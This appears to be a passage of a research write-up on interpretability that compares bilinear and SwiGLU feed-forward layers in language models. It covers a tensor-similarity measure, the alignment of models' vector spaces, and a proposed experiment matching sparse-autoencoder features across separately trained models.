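One experiment in the study avoids the problem of separate inputs, but it leaves out SwiGLU. A bilinear network and a ReLU network each received a vector with three parts and learned to add the product of the first and second parts to the product of the second and third. Most hidden units in the bilinear network contributed to at most one product. Removing the units for one product eliminated nearly all of that product and preserved more than 90% of the other. The ReLU network used most of its units for both products, so removing one product damaged the other. Adding SwiGLU to this experiment would show whether its units specialize in the same way.

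### Tensor similarity and its limits for SwiGLU

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* offers a way to compare input directions and combination rules together, without choosing individual eigenvectors. Suppose two bias-free bilinear layers have interaction matrices A and B for the same output. The measure starts from

⟨A, B⟩ = 2 · tr(AB) + tr(A) · tr(B)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This equals the average product of the two outputs when the input coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. Dividing by the square root of ⟨A, A⟩ · ⟨B, B⟩ gives a similarity between −1 and 1. For layers with several outputs, the inner products are sums over the outputs.

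For example, the unit that computes 2x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + x₂² has an inner product of 3 with the product x₁x₂. Their inner products with themselves are 28 and 1, so their similarity is 3/√28, or about 0.57. In a network with several bilinear layers, the calculation passes a matrix of inner products from each layer to the next, so it doesn't need to build the full polynomial.

The method requires the network to be a polynomial, which the paper names as its main limitation. This requirement excludes SwiGLU because Swish is not a polynomial. A researcher could still ignore Swish and apply the formula to SwiGLU weights, but this would compare only the even parts of the two layers. For example, reversing the signs of both the gate and value weights leaves the interaction matrix unchanged, so the similarity is exactly 1, even though a unit that gave 5.28 for some input would now give 0.72.

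For two single SwiGLU layers, the average product of their outputs over Gaussian inputs could still be calculated numerically. Each pair of hidden units, one from each layer, would need an integral over their two gates. The even and odd parts could be compared separately, because they are uncorrelated when the inputs are centred on zero. The method would not extend to deeper networks in the same way, because the output of a SwiGLU layer is not Gaussian and the next layer would need a new approximation.

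Separately trained language models are also hard to compare, even with bilinear layers, because the vectors between two layers can be rotated without changing a model's predictions if the weights on both sides compensate. Two models could therefore compute the same function with very different weights in a given layer. The paper avoids this problem by comparing entire networks from input to output, but softmax attention prevents that in an ordinary transformer. To compare single layers, a researcher would first have to align the two models' vector spaces, for instance by finding the rotation that best matches their activations on the same text.

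### A test with matched language models

The models from *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* are well suited to a direct test. Riggs released his 500-million-parameter models, and the two with softmax attention differ only in the feed-forward layer. He warns that the model names are inconsistent, so anyone using them should check the configuration files. The two checkpoints should also have about the same loss, because otherwise differences in how well the models learned could be mistaken for differences between the layers.

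The test needs at least one more model of each type, trained from a different random seed. Riggs does not mention any such models, but they should be affordable, given how little his experiments cost. With two bilinear and two SwiGLU models, a researcher could compare the difference between architectures with the difference between training runs of the same architecture.

To test for shared concepts, the researcher would run all four models on the same text and train SAEs on the output of a feed-forward layer at the same depth. As in *Towards Universality*, the researcher would then match each feature to the feature in every other model whose activations correlate with it most. Training two SAEs per model would show how much disagreement comes from the SAEs. All the SAEs should train for equally long, because Pearce and colleagues found that the low-rank structure of features depended heavily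 on training time. If one bilinear model's features matched SwiGLU features about as well as they matched the other bilinear model's features, the activation function would have no detectable effect on the concepts.

The researcher could then use the matched features as output directions for an eigendecomposition in both types of model, project each layer's inputs onto its own eigenvectors, and check whether the squared projections correlate across tokens. Comparing the eigenvectors' coordinates directly would be meaningless because the models have different vector spaces. High correlations would mean that the layers read from matching directions. Two bilinear models would again provide the baseline.

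A comparison of combination rules should start by measuring how much of a SwiGLU feature's activation comes from the even part of the layer. This requires no further training, because both the even and odd parts can be calculated from the gate and value on each token. If the even part predicts the activation well, the interaction matrix describes fairly well how the layer produces that feature. If the odd part matters more, the layer may combine its inputs in a way that no bilinear layer can reproduce, even when all the concepts and directions match.

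Negation would be a useful test case. Pearce and colleagues found their negation circuit in a much smaller model trained on children's stories, so the researcher would first have to find it in the larger bilinear models, then look for matching features in the SwiGLU models and vary the amount of negation and sentiment in the layer's input. In a bilinear layer, reversing the sign of both leaves their product unchanged. If a SwiGLU layer responded strongly to one combination and hardly at all to its reverse, it would share concepts and input directions with the bilinear model but combine them differently.
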